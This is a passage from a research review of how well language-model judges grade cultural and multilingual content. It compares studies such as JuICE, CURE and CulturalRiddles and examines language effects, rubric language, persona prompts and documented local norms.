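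| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Even the best judge missed 45% of the errors, and more than half of its markings matched no annotated error. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

Thick errors were harder to find. Across the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for factual inaccuracies, 0.25 to 0.55 for wrong connotations, and 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context. The pattern was similar when judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error, so difficulty in marking the exact words does not explain it.

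In the sentence task, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but caught only 24% of the faulty ones, which made up about 18% of the total.

No judge had a recall above 0.48 on the errors that people had marked. F1 was at most 0.26 on this subset, but recall is the fairer measure here because F1 counts a genuine error as a false alarm if only a model had found it in the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall of 0.46 and F1 of 0.25 imply a precision of about 0.17, compared with a precision of 0.46 on the full set.

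### Results by country and language

| Country and language | Annotated errors | Thick errors | F1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | F1, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 661 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| South Korea, Korean | 1,107 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| South Korea, English | 1,009 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 1,237 | 38% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Indonesia, English | 907 | 45% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
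| Bangladesh, Bengali | 1,734 | 36% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Bangladesh, English | 815 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Judges scored lowest on American responses and highest on Bengali ones, but this does not mean that they understand Bangladesh better than the United States. The American responses had fewer errors, so the same number of false alarms lowers precision more. A larger share of those errors were also thick, and American annotators accepted only 64% of each other's markings, compared with 87% for Bangladeshis reading Bengali.

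Basic language mistakes, which had little to do with culture, made up 60% of the errors people marked in Bengali. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* advises researchers to treat linguistic and cultural competence as separate abilities, but these F1 scores combine them.

Four models built for particular regions did not beat the best general ones, even in their own languages. EXAONE 4.5, a Korean-focused model with 33 billion parameters, scored 0.24 on the Korean responses, while the similarly sized Gemma scored 0.40.

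### Telling the judge what to look for

The researchers also gave Gemma definitions of the error categories and example paragraphs with the errors marked. Recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 improved by only 0.01, less than the variation between versions of the prompt.

Recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. When the examples contained only thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Examples evidently direct a judge toward similar errors. The benefit varied by country. Gemma's recall rose from 40% to 48% on English responses about Bangladesh, but only from 20% to 21% on those about the United States.

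Guidance raised recall of thick cultural errors by 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but slightly lowered F1 for both because false alarms increased. Guidance is therefore more useful when people check everything the judge flags than when nobody reviews its output.

### How the design affects the scores

In the first round, Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 4.9 errors per response and GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, while people marked 2.3. The full set therefore favors judges that mark the same errors as those two models, and Gemini and GPT models had the three highest scores. Their lead disappeared on the errors that people found, where Gemma scored 0.26 and both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.25.

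The models' explanations may also have persuaded annotators to accept errors they would not have noticed themselves. Annotators endorsed 84% to 93% of the models' markings but only 64% to 87% of each other's. A more benign explanation is that the models marked more thin errors, which are easier to confirm.

Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the errors into categories. Its agreement with a person on 191 errors (kappa 0.56) was close to the agreement between two people (0.59), so people also find the categories hard to separate. Random sorting mistakes would shrink the measured gap in recall between thin and thick errors, so the true gap could be larger. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the judges, and a systematic bias in its sorting could widen or narrow the measured gap.

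Keeping only unanimous errors makes the data more trustworthy but discards contested cases, which are probably thick more often than thin. If a judge reports one of these cases, it counts as a false alarm, so the judge's true precision is probably higher than the published figure. Most annotators came from university communities, 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men, and eight of the ten Koreans were 24 or younger. Annotators from other backgrounds, such as older Bangladeshi women, might object to different things.

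*JuICE* gives no score for a new native speaker doing the same task, so it is hard to know how far 0.51 falls short of human performance. People often mark different passages when they look for errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation of translation errors matched with an F1 of just 0.36, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.33. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between models and people on three tasks unrelated to culture, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. The task itself therefore probably accounts for some of the low scores in *JuICE*. The gap between thin and thick errors is better evidence of a cultural weakness than the overall F1.

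### Why *CURE* found better agreement

*CURE*, from November 2025, reports much better results with an older judge. Ten models explained their judgments about social situations, and GPT-5 scored the explanations. In a sample of 400 explanations, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81.

*CURE* describes its raters only as "three trained annotators" and does not say where they came from or how they were recruited. One of its four datasets covers 145 countries, so three people could not have had local knowledge of most of them. The annotators used the same rubrics as GPT-5, so their agreement with it, like the agreement in the study by Arif and colleagues, is weak evidence of local approval.

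The rubrics also specified much of what the judge had to check. To score how fully an explanation covered a norm, the judge received the documented norm and checked whether the explanation contained all its essential elements. To score an explanation of a symbol, it received the symbol's name. A *CURE* judge would therefore know to check jasmine, while a *JuICE* judge had to notice it in a response of up to 400 words.

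*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested how much the rubric matters by changing it while keeping the same answers to cultural questions, the same five judge models and the same three human raters. When they graded task quality, agreement between the judges and the raters was 88% as high as agreement among the raters. Under two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

The rubric probably explains much of the difference between *CURE* and *JuICE*. The measures also differ, since F1 penalizes every miss and false alarm and correlation does not. *CURE* adjusted its scoring after examining disagreements, and does not report testing the adjusted scoring on new responses. A correction for length, for example, raised one correlation from 0.75 to 0.81. Rerunning *CURE*'s judge without the documented norms would show how much of the agreement depends on them.

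Even with the norms, the judge struggled with finer distinctions. Of the 78 worst disagreements, 38% involved differences between subgroups within a country, and in another 24% the judge confused length with coherence.

### Valid answers that judges reject

Judges can also reject answers that local people accept. The best evidence comes from *CulturalRiddles* (October 2026), for which 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 riddles about 62 communities. One riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so this means November 9, and the expected answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate".

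Native speakers graded 68,067 different answers from language models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then graded a large sample of them. The judges' prompt included the expected answer and a note that another answer could be correct if it fit the clues.

The judges agreed with native speakers on whether an answer was correct about as well as two native speakers agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, compared with 0.80). But they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that native speakers had labeled simply correct. Valid but different answers made up only about 6% of the responses that people or simple rules had scored, so rejecting them barely affected overall agreement.

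Each judge also accepted about 58% of the wrong answers most similar to the expected one. A judge that relies too heavily on this similarity would accept wrong answers that resemble the expected one and reject valid answers that don't, whatever its cultural norms.

The two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. If each were wrong on 10% of answers and their errors were independent, each would repeat only about 10% of the other's errors. The high overlap limits how many errors a panel of such judges could correct. It could come from similar training, from grading against the same expected answer, or from some answers being hard for anyone to grade.

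The 25% to 29% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because native speakers often disagreed about which of 13 types an answer belonged to, such as "different valid answer" or "hallucinated" (kappa 0.31). *CulturalRiddles* does not report how often a second native speaker rejected the valid alternatives. If a second speaker rejected 20% of them, the judges would be only slightly worse than people.

### Foreign norm, missing knowledge or inattention

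A judge could approve the jasmine sentence for several reasons. It may apply a foreign norm, grading by what jasmine means elsewhere despite having learned the Indonesian meaning. It may never have learned the Indonesian meaning. Or it may have learned it but overlook it when checking the story.

A judge that applies a foreign norm is easy to confuse with one that doesn't know the local meaning, because a judge without that knowledge falls back on its defaults. Once given the local information, a judge that lacked knowledge should find the error, but one that applies a foreign norm may still approve the sentence.

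There is reasonable evidence that judges miss cultural errors through inattention. In *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India found that six models often misrepresented Indian cultures in stories, yet models answered direct questions about the same cultural knowledge with high accuracy. Those models were writing rather than judging, but the guidance experiments in *JuICE* also support this explanation. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of error types and a few examples raised its recall of thick cultural errors by 12 points, though this could not have taught it much about Indonesia or Bangladesh. The low scores on American responses are also consistent with inattention, since American culture is well represented in these models' training text.

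Web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on the riddles by 11.8 points, so more information does not always help. The answer to one Kenyan riddle, about the "home of the Lunatic Express", is the Railway Museum in Nairobi. Several models had the relevant fact but missed the word "home" and named the railway.

Models are more likely to lack knowledge about communities with little written material. No model solved more than 22% of the riddles from the Lumasaba community in Uganda or the Mongondow community in Indonesia. But *CulturalRiddles* acknowledges that a wrong answer does not show whether a model lacked a fact or misread a clue. Solving a riddle is also harder than grading an answer when the solution is provided.

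The evidence that judges apply a foreign norm is the least direct. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that when the prompt named no society, models' estimates of norms were closest to their estimates for the United States. This suggests an American default, but the study could not separate limited knowledge from poor prompting or poor calibration. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignored a supplied answer that conflicted with what they had learned. They might also ignore a local norm given in the prompt, though that experiment used factual questions with deliberately swapped answers.

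Researchers could separate the explanations by taking errors that a judge missed and questioning it in stages. For the jasmine sentence, each explanation predicts a different set of results:

| What the researcher does | Inattention | Missing knowledge | Foreign norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what a sudden scent of jasmine suggests in Java | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
| Points to the sentence and asks whether it suits the story | Finds the error | Misses it | Misses it |
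| States the local meaning and asks again | Finds the error | Finds the error | May still miss it |

Identifying a foreign norm in a judge's verdicts would also require raters from other countries. If a judge applies American norms, its verdicts should match those of American raters, including when it objects to something Indonesians accept. Neither *JuICE* nor *CulturalRiddles* made this comparison. *JuICE* does explain every error, and researchers could turn these explanations into direct questions, as *TALES* did with its annotations.

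A simpler test for the rejected riddle answers would be to hide the expected answer and ask the judge whether the alternative fits the clues. If the judge then accepts most of the valid alternatives, showing it the expected answer caused the rejections, and a better prompt might fix this without teaching the judge anything about the culture.

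## Separating the effect of language from the effect of culture

When a judge model misgrades Hindi advice about marriage, the cause may be a poor grasp of Hindi, of Indian norms, or of both. Comparing that grade with one for American advice in English can't show which, because the language and the norms change together.

### Four combinations of language and content

To tell the two causes apart, a researcher needs responses in both languages, some that depend on local norms and some that don't. The numbers in this invented example are the judge's average score minus the average score from Indian raters, on a scale from 1 to 5:

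| | Unit conversions | Advice to an Indian user about marriage |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Hindi | +0.5 | +1.3 |

On unit conversions, where no Indian norm applies, switching from English to Hindi raises the judge's error by 0.4 points, from 0.1 to 0.5. In English, where the judge's Hindi can't matter, the error is 0.5 points higher on marriage advice than on conversions. If the two effects added up, the error on Hindi marriage advice would be 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0. It is 1.3, so the judge has some further difficulty with Indian norms in Hindi text. A researcher who compared only English conversions with Hindi marriage advice would see a gap of 1.2 points and might attribute all of it to culture.

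The English and Hindi responses have to be translations of each other. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models give culturally different answers when users ask the same everyday question in different languages, so collecting separate responses in each language would change the content as well as the language. The same raters should grade both versions, or a difference between two groups of raters could be mistaken for an effect of language.

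### The same responses in 23 languages

The most detailed evidence on language alone dates from July 2026. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used RewardBench, a collection of English prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and professional translations of it into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges scored the responses from 1 to 5. Four reward models scored them without a rubric, and the researchers standardized those scores. These are the averages for some of the languages:

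| Language | Prompted judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardized) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted judges' highest and lowest averages are about half a point apart. Hindi accounts for much of that gap, since the other 22 languages span only 0.31 points.

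Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. The rank correlation between a language's score and its share of a large web archive was −0.81 for the reward models and weaker for the prompted judges. English ranked last with the reward models and near the bottom with the prompted judges, the opposite of what a simple preference for English would produce.

One exception was M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight models trained specifically for multilingual grading, which scored safety responses 0.76 points lower in Arabic than in English. The study classes all 23 languages, even the "lower-resource" ones, as high- or mid-resource, so the trend may not extend to languages such as Yoruba or Xichangana.

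Cultural norms can't explain the whole difference between Hindi and English scores. A judge might treat Hindi as a cue to apply Indian norms, under which the same text can deserve a different grade. But the prompted judges scored Hindi responses 0.33 points above English ones on math and programming, where no such norms apply. The gap was about the same on safety questions (0.32), where local norms are more likely to matter.

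The judges may be missing mistakes in Hindi rather than scoring Hindi higher in general. Zhou, Resck and colleagues calculated these averages from the worse response in each pair, to avoid having too many top scores. A judge that misses mistakes in Hindi would score a flawed Hindi response too high and a good one about right, while a judge that scores Hindi higher in general would raise both. Calculating the same averages for the better responses would therefore help to separate the two explanations.

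The researchers suggest that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured how improbable each response was according to the language model underlying each reward model. Languages with more improbable text got higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). But within a language, the more improbable chat responses mostly got lower scores, and language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for improbability. Uncertainty therefore explains at most part of the difference between languages.

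The prompted judges received the rubric in the language of the response, so translated instructions may have contributed to their shift, but not to the reward models' shift. Two other judges also shifted, GPT-4.1-mini by 0.55 to 0.63 points and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, by 0.71 to 1.28 points. Neither is close to today's leading models.

### Correct rankings with different pass marks

A judge can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be stricter in one language than in another. Suppose a judge scores a better and a worse response in English and in Hindi, and any response that scores 3.5 or more passes:

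| | Better response | Worse response | Higher score goes to | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8 | 3.2 | Better response | Better response only |
| Hindi | 4.3 | 3.7 | Better response | Both |

Both responses score 0.5 points higher in Hindi than in English, so the difference between them is 0.6 points in both languages and the judge ranks them correctly in both. But a pass mark of 3.5 in Hindi is only as demanding as one of 3.0 in English. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs a judge ranks correctly, is 100% in both languages, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

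A reward model called Skywork-LLaMA-8B showed a similar pattern. On safety questions, it ranked 93% of English response pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But with one pass mark for all languages, 23% of English responses passed, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones, about the largest gap in the study. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the worse response accepted the question's premise. It scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

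Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount narrowed the gaps in pass rates by 61% on average. The remaining gap is harder to remove because the shift in scores varies from one response to another. The correction also requires knowing which language a response is in, and language-detection software is unreliable on text that mixes languages.

### Consistency, accuracy and preference

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used five tasks covering 25 languages in total and treated each language as a separate grader, measuring consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. The raw agreement is the share of language pairs in which the judge gives an answer the same verdict, averaged over all answers. The correction for chance works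 as it does for two graders.

Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but the values they publish for five judges on five tasks average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages than for lower-resource ones such as Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

These kappas can make judges look more erratic than they are. All the answers were correct reference answers, so a good judge marks nearly all of them correct and chance agreement is very high. On a reading comprehension task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. Chance agreement at that rate is 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955, so a kappa of 0.14 means its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had a similar kappa of 0.07, but it accepted only 79% of the same answers, so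 its verdicts matched only 69% of the time, which is a serious inconsistency.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges exam questions in English and 14 other languages, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to choose between. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other in another language, most judges leaned toward the English answer if the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favored the English answer, while M-Prometheus almost always favored the answer in the other language.

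The results on leniency and accuracy are compatible, since a judge can be both more lenient and less accurate in Hindi. The preference for English answers is harder to reconcile with higher scores for lower-resource languages. The judges and tasks differed, and a judge may behave differently when comparing an English and a Hindi answer side by side than when scoring each separately.

The gap between English and other languages was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in math and engineering. This difference may not be an effect of culture, because the questions are translations of an English-language exam. A Swahili version of an economics question tests English-language course material in Swahili, not Kenyan or Tanzanian norms. Some of the gap may come from vocabulary that is harder to translate than an equation.

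*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) also tests directly for a preference. Its method, Judge-LS, starts with 419 pairs of responses in which one response follows the user's instructions better than the other. GPT-4.1 mini was told to preserve every mistake as it translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then compared the responses in each version.

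Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed from the English version to one of the others. Accuracy was highest in English for all four judges. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 78.8% to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. Random variation on close calls could explain some of the changed verdicts, but it would correct about as many as it spoiled rather than lower accuracy. Imperfect translation may explain part of the drop.

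When Yin had the four judges compare a good English response with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they did pick one, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the Chinese version in 15.0% of all comparisons and the English version in 2.6%. Lower accuracy in a language therefore doesn't imply a bias against responses written in it.

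### The language of the judge's instructions

A researcher who grades Hindi responses can write the rubric in English or in Hindi. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested this choice in 27 languages, mostly on texts written by people. They translated the instructions, rubric and score definitions into the language of the response and left the response alone. They also compared the judges with human raters on machine translations involving African languages:

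| Judge | Change in average score after translating the instructions | Correlation with raters, English instructions | Correlation with raters, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

When the prompts were translated, Gemma's scores rose and Aya's fell on identical content. In Yoruba, Aya's average dropped by 2.16 points on the five-point scale. Gemma had scored unusually low under the basic English prompt, so part of its rise may be a return to normal. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, and a poor translation could also lower scores. Still, the effect of translation clearly depends on the judge. This is a problem because studies commonly rely on a single judge, according to *Challenges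 and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

Other experiments favor English instructions. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained small judges to grade Spanish and Basque responses. The judges came closer to the reference scores when the rubric and instructions stayed in English. However, GPT-4o had written the responses to earn particular scores, so the reference reflected how GPT-4o interpreted each score rather than how Spanish or Basque readers rated the responses.

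Translating instructions can reduce agreement between judges. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) gave six inexpensive judges the same Korean conversations with rubrics in Korean or English. Judges from different companies agreed with each other less when the rubrics were in Korean (kappa 0.69, compared with 0.75 in English). The difference was largest for negative rules in short constructed conversations, where kappa was 0.51 with Korean rubrics and 0.78 with English ones.

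One Korean rule said that a counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified that the counselor had summarized, but marked the rule as broken because it reversed the double negative. This is a language error with no cultural component, and positive wording would probably prevent it. Han and Kim collected no human grades, and Claude wrote the rubrics in both languages without human review, so awkward Korean may have added to the gap.

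English instructions also carry risks. In exploratory checks on health questions, *Judging the Judges* found that English replies to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish replies when the rubrics were in English. Translating the rubrics raised the Spanish replies' scores. The paper also cites work on Japanese in which English rubrics penalized appropriate answers and many criteria needed adapting to Japan. Such criteria are the clearest way that choosing an English rubric can bring in foreign norms, and translation alone would not fix them because the problem is what they require.

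Translating the responses into English is another option. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared grades for translated responses with grades for the originals and found the two sets close in most languages. In Zulu, the translated responses seemed more supportive of limiting rights and received more extreme scores.

Prompting a judge in a local language doesn't necessarily make it grade like local people. In VOIR DIRE, the judge that came closest to American opinions of Chinese images had a prompt in Chinese.

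### The safety institutes' joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) compares a judge model's grades with human grades in ten languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise, working with government institutes and partner bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated safety tests from English into nine languages and gave the tests to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Each institute then graded responses in one to three languages.

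The judge's labels differed from the human labels in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases, 10.6% of Mandarin Chinese cases, and between 6.7% and 8.9% of cases in Korean, French and Farsi. No other language exceeded 5%. That includes Kiswahili, which has far less text online than Japanese, so a lack of training text can't explain the ranking of languages. Different people graded each language, often with little cross-checking, so a strict team in one country could raise its figure even if the judge behaved the same way.

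The judge and the human grader disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one privacy case, a response explained what a DNA test on another person's hair would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it as factual and properly cautioned, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. The judge made the same kind of mistake in English, so it is not a cultural difference, and knowledge of Japanese or Telugu norms would not have corrected it. A reader who saw only the 18.9% figure might easily attribute such mistakes to culture.

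The Cantonese results do include a problem with local norms. Canada's team, which graded the responses, reported that the judge failed to account for regional context. The prompts were in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the team applied the laws and culture relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A judge that treated the poem as still protected would reject a harmless response.

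Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong and Vancouver share a language but live under different laws, so even a judge with perfect Cantonese could not tell which law applies unless the prompt names the place. The team also reported problems less related to region, such as the judge accepting encouragement of harmful ideas as long as the response gave no detailed steps. The report doesn't give the number of Cantonese disagreements each problem caused, so the share caused by cultural differences is unknown.

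### Studies that vary the cultural content

Most of this evidence concerns only content without local norms. The table shows which of the four combinations each study covers:

| Study | English, no local norms | Other language, no local norms | English, local norms | Local language, local norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fu and Liu | Yes | Yes | No | No |
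| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vij and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | A few prompts |
| *JuICE* | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watts and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *One Model, Many Morals* | English-origin dilemmas | English-origin dilemmas | Chinese-origin dilemmas | Chinese-origin dilemmas |

The judges in *JuICE* had a different task in each language, because the English and local-language responses are not translations of each other and language mistakes make up a larger share of the errors in the local-language responses.

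The best evidence of a cultural effect with language held constant comes from *PARIKSHA*, a study of ten Indian languages by Watts and colleagues. When GPT-4-32K scored responses one at a time, it agreed with human raters less on cultural questions than on others. The raters agreed with one another about equally on both kinds of question, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the difference. Local vocabulary might explain it, because a question about a Telugu birth custom, for example, may also use rarer words. Having the judge score English translations of the same responses would show whether the difference persists in its strongest language.

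*SPLIT* (2026), which covers English and Ukrainian, also compares two criteria on the same 300 responses. Scores from a group of judge models correlated weakly with human scores for empathy (0.20) and showed no significant correlation for cultural grounding (−0.10). Both correlations are so low that the difference between them is only modest evidence that the judges are weaker on culture specifically.

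*One Model, Many Morals* comes closest to covering all four combinations, though its 13 models judged whether actions in moral dilemmas were permissible and did not grade responses. The researchers took dilemmas and their human labels from English and Chinese sources, then translated both sets of dilemmas into several languages. If a Chinese prompt led models to apply Chinese norms, they should have matched the Chinese labels best in Chinese, but they matched them slightly better in English and best in Russian. Agreement was low in every language, with a top F1 of 0.51, and the dilemmas were machine-translated, so a small advantage for Chinese could have gone unnoticed.

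The local language seems to help models recall facts about a culture. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about Chinese culture in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesian culture in Indonesian than in English. The models were not grading, but if judges behave the same way, a prompt in Indonesian might help one recall what jasmine is associated with in Java without making it grade the story as Indonesian readers would.

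## Giving a single judge local norms

To make a judge apply local norms, researchers have tried four methods that are more direct than changing the language. A persona prompt gives the judge little more than a country's name, and a documented norm adds a sentence about what people there expect. Graded examples provide a few verdicts from local raters, and training can provide thousands.

### Persona prompts

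For the marriage question, a persona prompt might be "Grade this response as a person from India would." The prompt is one sentence long and requires no human labor. It contains no information about India, so any improvement must come from what the model already learned.

Researchers can test a persona by checking whether it helps a judge predict the ratings of real people who fit the description. Early results were poor. Beck and colleagues (2024) and Hu and Collier (2024) gave models the demographic details of individual raters. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that such prompts predict individual ratings badly. It reports the same result for Llama 3, where adding a rater's age, gender, race and education had inconsistent effects across five tasks.

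Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, explain much of that inconsistency. They had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short English texts were, with and without a profile of the rater. They then compared the probability a model gave each of the five ratings with the ratings of real people in that group:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

The distance is the average number of scale steps the model's probability would have to move to match the group's ratings. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

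Without a profile, the judges came closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding one helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models (the kind used in chatbots), hurt five and left two unchanged. Profiles brought these judges slightly closer to White raters and to men, but moved them away from Black raters, Asian raters and women. On offensiveness, similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074, or about 0.3 of a step on the scale. Larger models responded no better to profiles than smaller ones.

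If a profile worked, it would move a judge's ratings by as much as the group really differs from the average rater. These are some of the results for the instruction-tuned judges, converted to points on the five-point scale:

| Task and profile | How the group differs from the average rater | How the profile moved the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
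| Offensiveness, White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |

Women rated offensiveness almost the same as the average rater, but the judges gave higher offensiveness ratings when told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that women take offense more easily. Telling the judges to answer as an Asian rater moved their politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

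A profile can also improve agreement for the wrong reason. Without a profile, the judges rated politeness about 0.8 points too low, so almost any increase helped, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A researcher who tested only an Indian persona against Indian raters could miss this problem. If the judge scores everything a point too high and the persona lowers every score by a point, agreement improves, but a Brazilian persona with the same effect would improve agreement with the Indian raters just as much.

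Grading the same responses under another country's persona would expose this. The judges in VOIR DIRE pass a version of that check, since Lee and colleagues found smaller errors when the persona matched the culture in the image. Occhipinti and colleagues did not include country in their profiles, so their results apply to national personas only by analogy.

### One persona for a divided country

In one Reddit comment from the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, the writer complained about laws restricting what women do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Given a woman's profile, Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to represent women in general, but the model's estimate clearly described these four poorly.

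Instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability like this. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one rating) to 1 (an even spread), they averaged 0.27, compared with 0.92 for the same kinds of model before instruction tuning.

A national persona can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose 60% of people in a country prefer Model Y's marriage advice and 40% prefer Model X's. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice will show 100% support for Y, however many times it is asked. This is a realistic concern for India, where Zhang and colleagues found substantial groups on both sides of the value questions they studied, and for France, whose five raters in the study by Ayad and colleagues barely agreed with each other. Several personas from one country could represent some of this disagreement, but only if they differ in the ways real people do.

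A second judge model also can't be relied on to assess whether a persona is realistic. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), three Singaporeans or long-term residents compared responses that models wrote in the role of particular groups in Singapore. A judge model agreed with them fairly well on which response expressed the right value (weighted kappa 0.63) but much less on which had an authentic tone and reasoning (0.32). People may also agree less with each other about authenticity.

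A persona doesn't have the same effect as using the local language, either. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, asked eight models 600 questions about personal conflicts. The models recommended confrontation more often when they answered in English as a "native speaker" of another language than when they answered in that language. Won and Hu tested advice rather than grading, and did not check either set of answers against real speakers. Their results suggest that a judge with a Korean persona and a judge prompted in Korean could reach different verdicts.

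### Documented norms

A documented norm replaces the model's guess about a country with an explicit standard, so its quality depends on who wrote it. Arif and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro break each country's Cultural Atlas profile into single norms and write a situation for each. Three annotators rated how well a sample of the situations reflected the norms they were written for, and the average was 4.79 out of 5. This rating confirms that the situations match the norms, but not that people in the 75 countries hold those norms.

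*XL-SafetyBench* relied on native speakers who had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had a degree and expertise in a field such as law, linguistics or AI safety. Their time in the country makes them better placed to notice a mistake, but older people or people without degrees might describe some customs differently.

A norm can also go out of date without affecting the figures used to validate the judge. If Indonesians began opening presents in front of their guests, a judge with the old norm would keep marking this down. Human raters given the same norm would too, so kappa would stay high. Only people who grade by their own sense of what is appropriate would reveal the problem.

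The gift norm, "Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving," also shows what happens when judging becomes a matching task. Suppose a model advises an Indonesian host to open a present at once to show how pleased they are. A judge without the norm might consider this warm and polite, but a judge given the norm fails the response because the advice contradicts it.

Now suppose the guest explains that the parcel is an ice cream cake for the party and asks the host to open it. The model advises opening it and serving the cake. A judge that applied the norm literally would fail this response too, although most hosts would probably do the same. The judges that Arif and colleagues tested tended to read norms more strictly than people did. Stating the reason for a norm might help a judge recognize exceptions. When the models gave advice, it fit the norm 8 to 13 percentage points more often if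 they were given both the country and a relevant value, such as avoiding offense, than if they were given the country alone.

A wrong norm may do more damage than no norm at all. Arif and colleagues gave three models the opposite of the documented norm and counted how often their advice still fit the real one:

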